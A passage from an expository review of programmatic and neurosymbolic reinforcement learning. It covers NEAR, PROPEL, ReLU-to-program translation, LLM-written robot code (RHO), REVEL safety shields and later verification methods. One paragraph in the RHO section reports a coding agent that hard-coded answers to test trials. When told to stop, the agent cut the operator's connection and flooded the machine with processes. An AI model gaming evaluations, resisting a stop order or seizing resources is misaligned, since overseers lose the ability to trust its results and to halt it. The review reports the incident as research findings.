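| Mice, sniffing | 0.446 | 0.369 | 0.338 | 0.481 |
| Mice, no behavior of interest | 0.768 | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.785 |
| Flies, seven actions | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.868 | 0.964 |
| Basketball, player with the ball | 0.903 | 0.918 | 0.857 | 0.950 |

NEAR clearly outperformed the other search methods on the mouse-sniffing and basketball tasks. Its advantage was small on the fly task, and it had none on the other mouse task. The neural network scored highest on all four.

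With a heavy penalty on length, NEAR found a short program that reports a sniff when the intruder mouse is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom. It scored only 0.22, but a reader can see at once that it relies on where the mice are and ignores what they are doing. A longer program scored 0.46, and the researchers found it harder to interpret. Its "if" smoothly blends both branches, so reading it as a strict choice only approximates what the program computes.

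None of these tasks is reinforcement learning, because the labels are fixed and a classification doesn't affect what the mice do next. Shah and his co-authors list reinforcement learning as future work. One obstacle is the amount of training required. NEAR trains networks for every unfinished program it considers, and in reinforcement learning each training run could take millions of steps in the environment.

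Both systems belong to neurosymbolic programming, which combines neural networks with programs in a symbolic language. In his thesis, Verma describes the general scheme as training a neural network and then transferring what it learned to a constrained program. PROPEL fits that description closely, but NEAR uses neural networks only to guide the search, and none remain in the finished program.

### Learning programs without an oracle

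Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, trained programs without a teacher. Their method represents all programs up to a set depth as one large formula, with adjustable weights on the choices among grammar rules. It alternates between adjusting the programs' constants and these weights to raise the reward, then keeps the most likely program and trains it further.

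On four simulated robot tasks, Qiu and Zhu compared their programs with ones that imitated a neural oracle, measuring how far from the goal the robot ended up as a fraction of its starting distance. The robot ended at 0.03 to 0.14 with their programs and at 0.26 to 0.67 with the imitating programs. However, Qiu and Zhu's programs mostly choose and blend ready-made neural skills, such as "move up" for a four-legged robot, so a reader can see which skill is in use but not how the robot moves its legs. When Qiu and Zhu replaced the skills with simple linear formulas, the distances rose to between 0.36 and 0.95.

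An even simpler route is to train a small network and rewrite it as a program. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, used networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units have positive inputs, the network reduces to a linear formula, so each unit can be written as an if statement and the resulting program computes exactly what the network does. For the continuous MountainCar task, a network with one hidden unit became, after some simplification, "if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise accelerate right". It scored 92.2, where 90 counts as solving the task.

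With six units, which give at most 64 branches, Orfanos and Lelis's programs beat those of NDPS on seven of eight control tasks. They did not run PROPEL, because earlier work had found that NDPS does better on these tasks. Their NDPS runs scored −146.7 on Pendulum, far better than the −435.71 reported for NDPS in the PROPEL paper and better than the scores reported there for PROPEL's programs. The policy languages and the number of runs differed, but the gap could still mean that the PROPEL experiments used a weak version of NDPS.

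The translation also complicates Verma's contrast between programs and networks. In a language of if statements and linear formulas, a small ReLU network and its program are the same policy written in two ways, so any advantage of programs must come from small size or useful building blocks. For networks with 32 units, the programs used roughly 200 to 5,000 branches in 100 test episodes, too many for anyone to read. The method cannot produce loops, and Orfanos and Lelis acknowledge that they did not test whether people understand the programs.

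### Robot policies written by language models

Language models can now write the whole policy. In *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent improves a folder of program files that control a simulated robot arm. The agent sees how the current version failed, edits several files, tries the changes in the simulator and submits a new version. If the new version earns more reward than the one it was edited from on a small batch of tasks, it goes on to further tests. The search also keeps versions that are best on only some of the test cases, because a later edit may turn one of them into the best overall. In the main tests, the final program runs without a language model.

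On seven tasks with 100 trials each, the program succeeded in 70 percent of trials. It wiped up a spill in every trial but assembled a nut only once. A single session with the same coding agent, without the repeated search, produced a program that succeeded in 30 percent. The full search cost $2,821 in model usage. On a second benchmark, with objects moved or instructions changed, RHO succeeded 45 percent of the time, compared with 12.83 percent for π0.5, a neural policy that turns images and instructions directly into movements.

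NDPS needed a strict sketch to find a working racing program, but RHO did worse when its programs had to follow a strict form. With the language model Qwen3.6-27B, free-form code succeeded in 35 percent of trials, while code that had to be a finite-state machine (a fixed set of modes with rules for switching between them) succeeded in 18 percent. A language model has already learned a great deal about how to write robot code, so it needs a grammar less to narrow the search.

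Elmaaroufi and colleagues call the result highly interpretable. Engineers can find and change the rule for retrying a failed grasp, but reading a multi-file program takes much more work than reading one if statement. The code also relies on neural networks to recognize objects and plan grasps, so a proof about the code alone would not cover mistakes in what the robot sees.

In an early run of the search, an agent hard-coded solutions to individual trials. When told to stop, it cut off the operator's connection and flooded the computer with processes. The researchers then separated the agents from the scoring system and limited their access to the simulator.

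*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes a newer system in which agents also write the robot's tools as code, but a language model selects the next tool to run after each complete motion. Reading the code shows how each motion works, but not which one the model will select.

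## REVEL, an agent kept provably safe while it learns

Verma's proofs about the racing programs applied to finished policies. Safety during learning is harder to prove, because an agent must try actions before it knows where they lead, and because each update produces a new policy that the previous proof does not cover. A robot learning in the real world can injure someone before it has a finished policy to verify.

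*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, a system designed to keep every policy safe throughout training. REVEL verifies a policy much simpler than the neural network, called the shield, and lets the network act only when the shield could still keep the agent safe afterwards. It never verifies the network itself, which would have to be verified again after each update. Anderson and colleagues report that the best available tools failed to verify even one of their networks within half an hour.

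Earlier researchers built shields before training, left them unchanged, and used them only with finite sets of actions. REVEL works with continuous actions, such as any acceleration within a range, and improves the shield as the agent learns.

### How the network and the shield share control

REVEL needs a worst-case model of the environment, P#, where P#(s, a) is the set of all states that could follow action a in state s. It also needs an inductive invariant φ, a set of states that contains the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the agent can never leave while the shield is in control. If f is the network and g the shield, the combined policy is

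h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise.

The test in this formula is the safety monitor. It asks whether every state that could follow the network's action lies inside the invariant.

Suppose an agent's position x must stay within [−1, 1]. An action a moves the agent to x + a, give or take a disturbance of up to 0.1. The shield's action is −0.5x, which moves the agent halfway back to the center, so the next position is 0.5x ± 0.1. If x is in [−1, 1], the next position is in [−0.6, 0.6]. The shield therefore keeps the agent within [−1, 1], which makes that interval an invariant.

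If the network outputs +0.05 at x = 0.8, the next position will be between 0.75 and 0.95, so the monitor allows the action. If it outputs +0.15, the agent could reach 1.05, so the shield replaces that action with −0.4, and the agent ends up between 0.3 and 0.5. In both cases the agent stays inside [−1, 1], where the same argument applies to the next step. The proof holds even if the network is untrained or random.

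The choice of invariant determines how much freedom the network has. The interval [−0.2, 0.2] is also an invariant for this shield, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. With that smaller set, the monitor would reject an action of +0.15 at x = 0, even though the agent would be far from danger.

### Improving the shield

A cautious shield can stop the network from trying good actions. REVEL therefore adapts the loop from PROPEL, with a proof added to the projection:

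1. Lift. Train a network to imitate the current shield, and combine the two. The result is safe because the shield and its invariant have not changed.
2. Update. Train the network to lower its cost, with the monitor checking every action.
3. Project. Search for a new shield that imitates the improved combined policy, prove it safe, and return to step 1.

The shields are piecewise linear, meaning that flat boundaries divide the state space into regions, each with its own linear formula for the action. To find a better shield, REVEL splits one region in two, fits a new formula in each part, and keeps the change if the new shield is closer to the combined policy.

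Every formula along the way has to be safe. If the example's shield is −kx, the next position is (1 − k)x ± 0.1, which stays within [−1, 1] for any k from 0.1 to 1.9. Finding the whole safe range would be intractable for realistic shields, so REVEL proves that a smaller range is safe, such as k from 0.4 to 0.6. It then adjusts k to imitate the combined policy more closely. If the adjustment takes k outside the proven range, REVEL moves it back to the nearest end. It then proves a new range around the new k and repeats.

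REVEL uses abstract interpretation for these proofs, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. REVEL tracks a simple shape, such as a box, that contains every state the agent could be in and possibly some it can never reach. If the box never includes an unsafe state, the agent can't enter one.

The extra states in the box can make a proof fail even though the policy is safe. In the example, software that treats the position and the shield's action as unrelated would add the intervals [−1, 1], [−0.5, 0.5] and [−0.1, 0.1] and get [−1.6, 1.6], which includes unsafe positions. If the software first simplifies x − 0.5x to 0.5x, it gets [−0.6, 0.6] and the proof succeeds. This kind of simplification is easy with linear formulas and much harder with a large network.

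### Why frequent interventions slow learning

Anderson and colleagues apply PROPEL's regret bound to the shields and add one term, Lζ, so that the bound becomes

O( σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ )

Here ζ is an upper limit on how often the shield takes over, and L measures how sharply the gradient of the cost can change between policies. While the shield is acting, a small change to the network has no effect on what the agent does, so those steps provide no information about how to improve the network. If the shield acts on a fifth of all steps, the new term is 0.2L, and more training rounds do not shrink it.

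The published proof of REVEL's regret bound drops a constant that does not shrink with ζ, but this gap is easy to close. REVEL's gradient differs from the true one only on steps where the shield acts, and the proof already assumes that each step's contribution is bounded, so the error is at most ζ times that bound. The assumption that cost is convex is a bigger weakness, as it was for PROPEL. Neither problem affects safety, which does not depend on the regret bound.

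### Ten control tasks

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. They compared it with DDPG with a reward penalty for unsafe behavior, a version of REVEL that kept its first shield throughout, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), a neural method designed to keep the expected total of a separate safety cost below a set limit.

REVEL's cost was no higher than DDPG's on seven of the ten tasks and slightly higher on two. REVEL beat CPO on four tasks and did slightly worse on two. It beat the fixed shield on four, two of them by a wide margin, so on most tasks updating the shield did not clearly lower the cost.

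The table shows the average number of safety violations per training run for DDPG and CPO, and how long REVEL spent on its network and on its shields.

| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL, minutes on network | REVEL, minutes on shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 32 | 89 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 16 | 157 |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 17 | 325 |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 16 | 213 |
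| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 16 | 425 |
| Obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 72 | 464 |
| Obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 | 73 | 361 |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 22 | 2 |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 | 1 |
| Loop around an obstacle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 73 | 265 |

DDPG and CPO each violated the safety property on eight of the ten tasks. Anderson and colleagues report no measured violation count for REVEL and rely on the proof of its safety.

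REVEL built only five new shields per run, but shield synthesis took 74 to 97 percent of the training time on eight of the tasks, averaging 87 percent. On the two-dimensional noisy road, synthesis averaged about 85 minutes per shield. It took almost no time on the pendulum and cruise-control tasks, which have simpler safety properties.

In the cruise-control task, the agent must follow another car as closely as possible. The plotted examples show how updating the shield can help. DDPG and CPO braked too late and hit the car. The agent with a fixed shield slowed down first, while REVEL, which updates its shield, closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided a crash.

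### What the guarantee depends on

The worst-case model has to be right. Anderson and colleagues wrote one by hand for each task, using linear upper and lower bounds for curved functions such as the sine. If the disturbance in the earlier example were really 0.3 instead of 0.1, the shield alone would keep the agent within [−0.8, 0.8]. But the monitor would still allow +0.05 at x = 0.8, and that action could take the agent to 1.15.

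Someone also has to supply the first shield and prove it is safe before learning starts. This is easy for a car that can brake and much harder for a robot that falls over if it stops moving. The safety property also has to describe the real danger. A rule that keeps a robot's center out of an obstacle but ignores the robot's width would let the robot scrape the obstacle.

In the experiments, the guarantee is only that the combined policy, starting from any state in φ, cannot violate the property within a fixed number of steps. A true invariant, such as [−1, 1] in the example, covers a run of any length.

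The paper warns that if the first or third condition fails, meaning the model or the property is wrong, users might believe a system is guaranteed safe when it is not, and "inexpert users may feel an unwarranted sense of security".

### Shields that need less from the designer

Later methods relax some of these conditions. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) builds on a method that replaces the precomputed invariant with a simulation. Before the network acts, the method simulates a backup policy, such as full braking, from the state the action would lead to. The network may act if the backup would bring the agent safely to rest.

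The ordinary version otherwise hands control to the backup, which often stops the agent in front of an obstacle. Banerjee and colleagues instead search for a sequence of five actions that makes progress and keeps the agent in states from which the backup could rescue it. On eight tasks with moving obstacles, this reduced interventions by 76 percent.

They also ran REVEL on five simpler tasks, and their method scored higher on all of them. On the road task, their method scored 22.7, while REVEL averaged 9.7 with a standard deviation of 16.4 across seeds. They left REVEL out of the tasks with moving obstacles because its worst-case model would have been hard to write. Their own method requires a simulator that predicts the next state exactly, with no randomness. Each planned intervention also takes about 0.4 seconds per step in their unoptimized code, which is too slow for many machines.

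*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model improve during operation. An expert writes a model with unknown quantities in it and proves the shield safe for every value within adjustable bounds. The agent then uses measurements to narrow the bounds, without needing a new proof. For example, if a train travels at 20 meters per second and its guaranteed braking is only 0.4 meters per second squared, the shield must reserve 20² / (2 × 0.4) = 500 meters for stopping. If measurements later raise the braking bound to 0.85, about 235 meters is enough. Because the measurements are noisy, the safety guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty, and the expert still has to write the right kind of model.

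In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate the model from data. They sample every action in every safety-relevant state, compute a range for the probability of each outcome, and build a shield that works even for the worst values in those ranges. If an action causes no accident in 100 tries, a 95 percent confidence interval still allows an accident probability of up to 3.6 percent. After 10,000 tries without an accident, the upper limit is 0.04 percent. The shields are therefore very cautious when data are scarce, and in one task small samples were not enough to build one. Agents with shields based on a single best estimate often earned more reward but frequently missed the required safety level.

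This removes the need to know the probabilities in advance, but the number of safety-relevant states must be finite. It also requires samples, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected in a simulator, where trying a dangerous action does no harm.

### Verifying the policy itself

König, Marton and colleagues (2026) point out in *VESPA* that a shield has to stay in place after training. They verify decision trees directly and retrain each tree from the states where its proof fails. On a version of MountainCar, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. The same verify-and-retrain process without the targeted starting states succeeded in 46 runs. On CartPole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 out of 200 before most runs exhausted the computer's memory.

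They also show why testing cannot replace a proof. One CartPole tree failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of a thousand episodes would almost certainly miss these failures. Bastani and colleagues had proved VIPER's CartPole tree correct for just 10 steps.

Tools for verifying neural networks have improved much since 2020. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one of the leading tools works. It encloses each curved or bent part of a network between two straight lines. If the input to a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 3, for instance, the output is at most 0.75x + 0.75. That bound is loose at x = 0, where the line gives 0.75 and the unit gives 0. If the tool splits the range at zero, the unit is exactly linear on each side and the error disappears. A graphics processor can check tens of thousands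 of such pieces at once. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and training can use the bounds to make the network easier to verify.

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) put this verifier inside the learning loop. They train a controller to be provably safe for one step, then two, and so on, and add controllers for starting states where the proof fails. They proved safety for 80 steps in lane following, 50 in avoiding moving vehicles and in flying a drone in two dimensions, and 15 in flying a drone in three dimensions. The best of five other methods reached between 4 and 14 steps on these tasks. No run from 10 million sampled starting states became unsafe within a full 500-step episode, though the proofs cover only the early part. In lane following, the reward was only 214, compared with 383 for the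 best alternative.

So verifying networks inside a learning loop is now feasible in some cases. But Wu and colleagues solve an easier problem than REVEL does, because they prove only that the finished controllers are safe, and the policies they try during training may be unsafe. They also need a known model of the environment, expressed as a neural network. REVEL's monitor only has to check one proposed action at a time, so its proof does not get harder as the network grows. A shield still has a clear advantage for an agent that must never make a dangerous move while learning.

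In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) reviews methods that build formal reasoning into training, including shields and learned certificates. He concludes that these methods still need an accurate model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment, need fully known and differentiable dynamics, or do not scale to large problems.

### CLAPS and AutoSpec

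Verma's later work also moved toward certifying networks directly. In 2023, he developed CLAPS with Đorđe Žikelić and others. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes CLAPS as learning neural policies with formal guarantees that they satisfy a task specification. The specifications are written in SpectRL, a logical language for tasks such as "reach the red region, then the green one, and avoid the wall throughout". CLAPS splits a task into stages, each with a region to reach and a region to avoid, and builds on earlier methods that certify policies for single stages.

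Someone still has to write the specification, and a correct one may be too coarse to learn from. In one example from the same paper, a robot has to reach an intermediate region and then a goal, but part of the intermediate region is a trap it can't leave. If the robot enters the trap, it completes the first stage but can never reach the goal.

Ambadkar and colleagues introduce AutoSpec, which looks for stages that the agent often fails and changes them in one of four ways. It can shrink a target region to the part that successful runs reached and exclude areas where runs failed. It can also add a waypoint, restrict where a stage begins, or send the agent by another route. They prove that the refinement is sound, meaning that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original.

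On randomly generated mazes of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate of a learning method called DiRL from about 20 to 60 percent. Average training time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec could not help another method, LSTS, on a task of the same size because some stages had no successful runs to learn from.

Soundness means that any run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. It does not prove that the learned policy satisfies either one, and even a refined specification that no run could satisfy would be sound. The 60 percent success rate is an estimate from 1,000 trial runs per stage, and about four in ten attempts still fail. AutoSpec also cannot detect a danger that the original specification leaves out, unless that danger stops the agent from completing the task.
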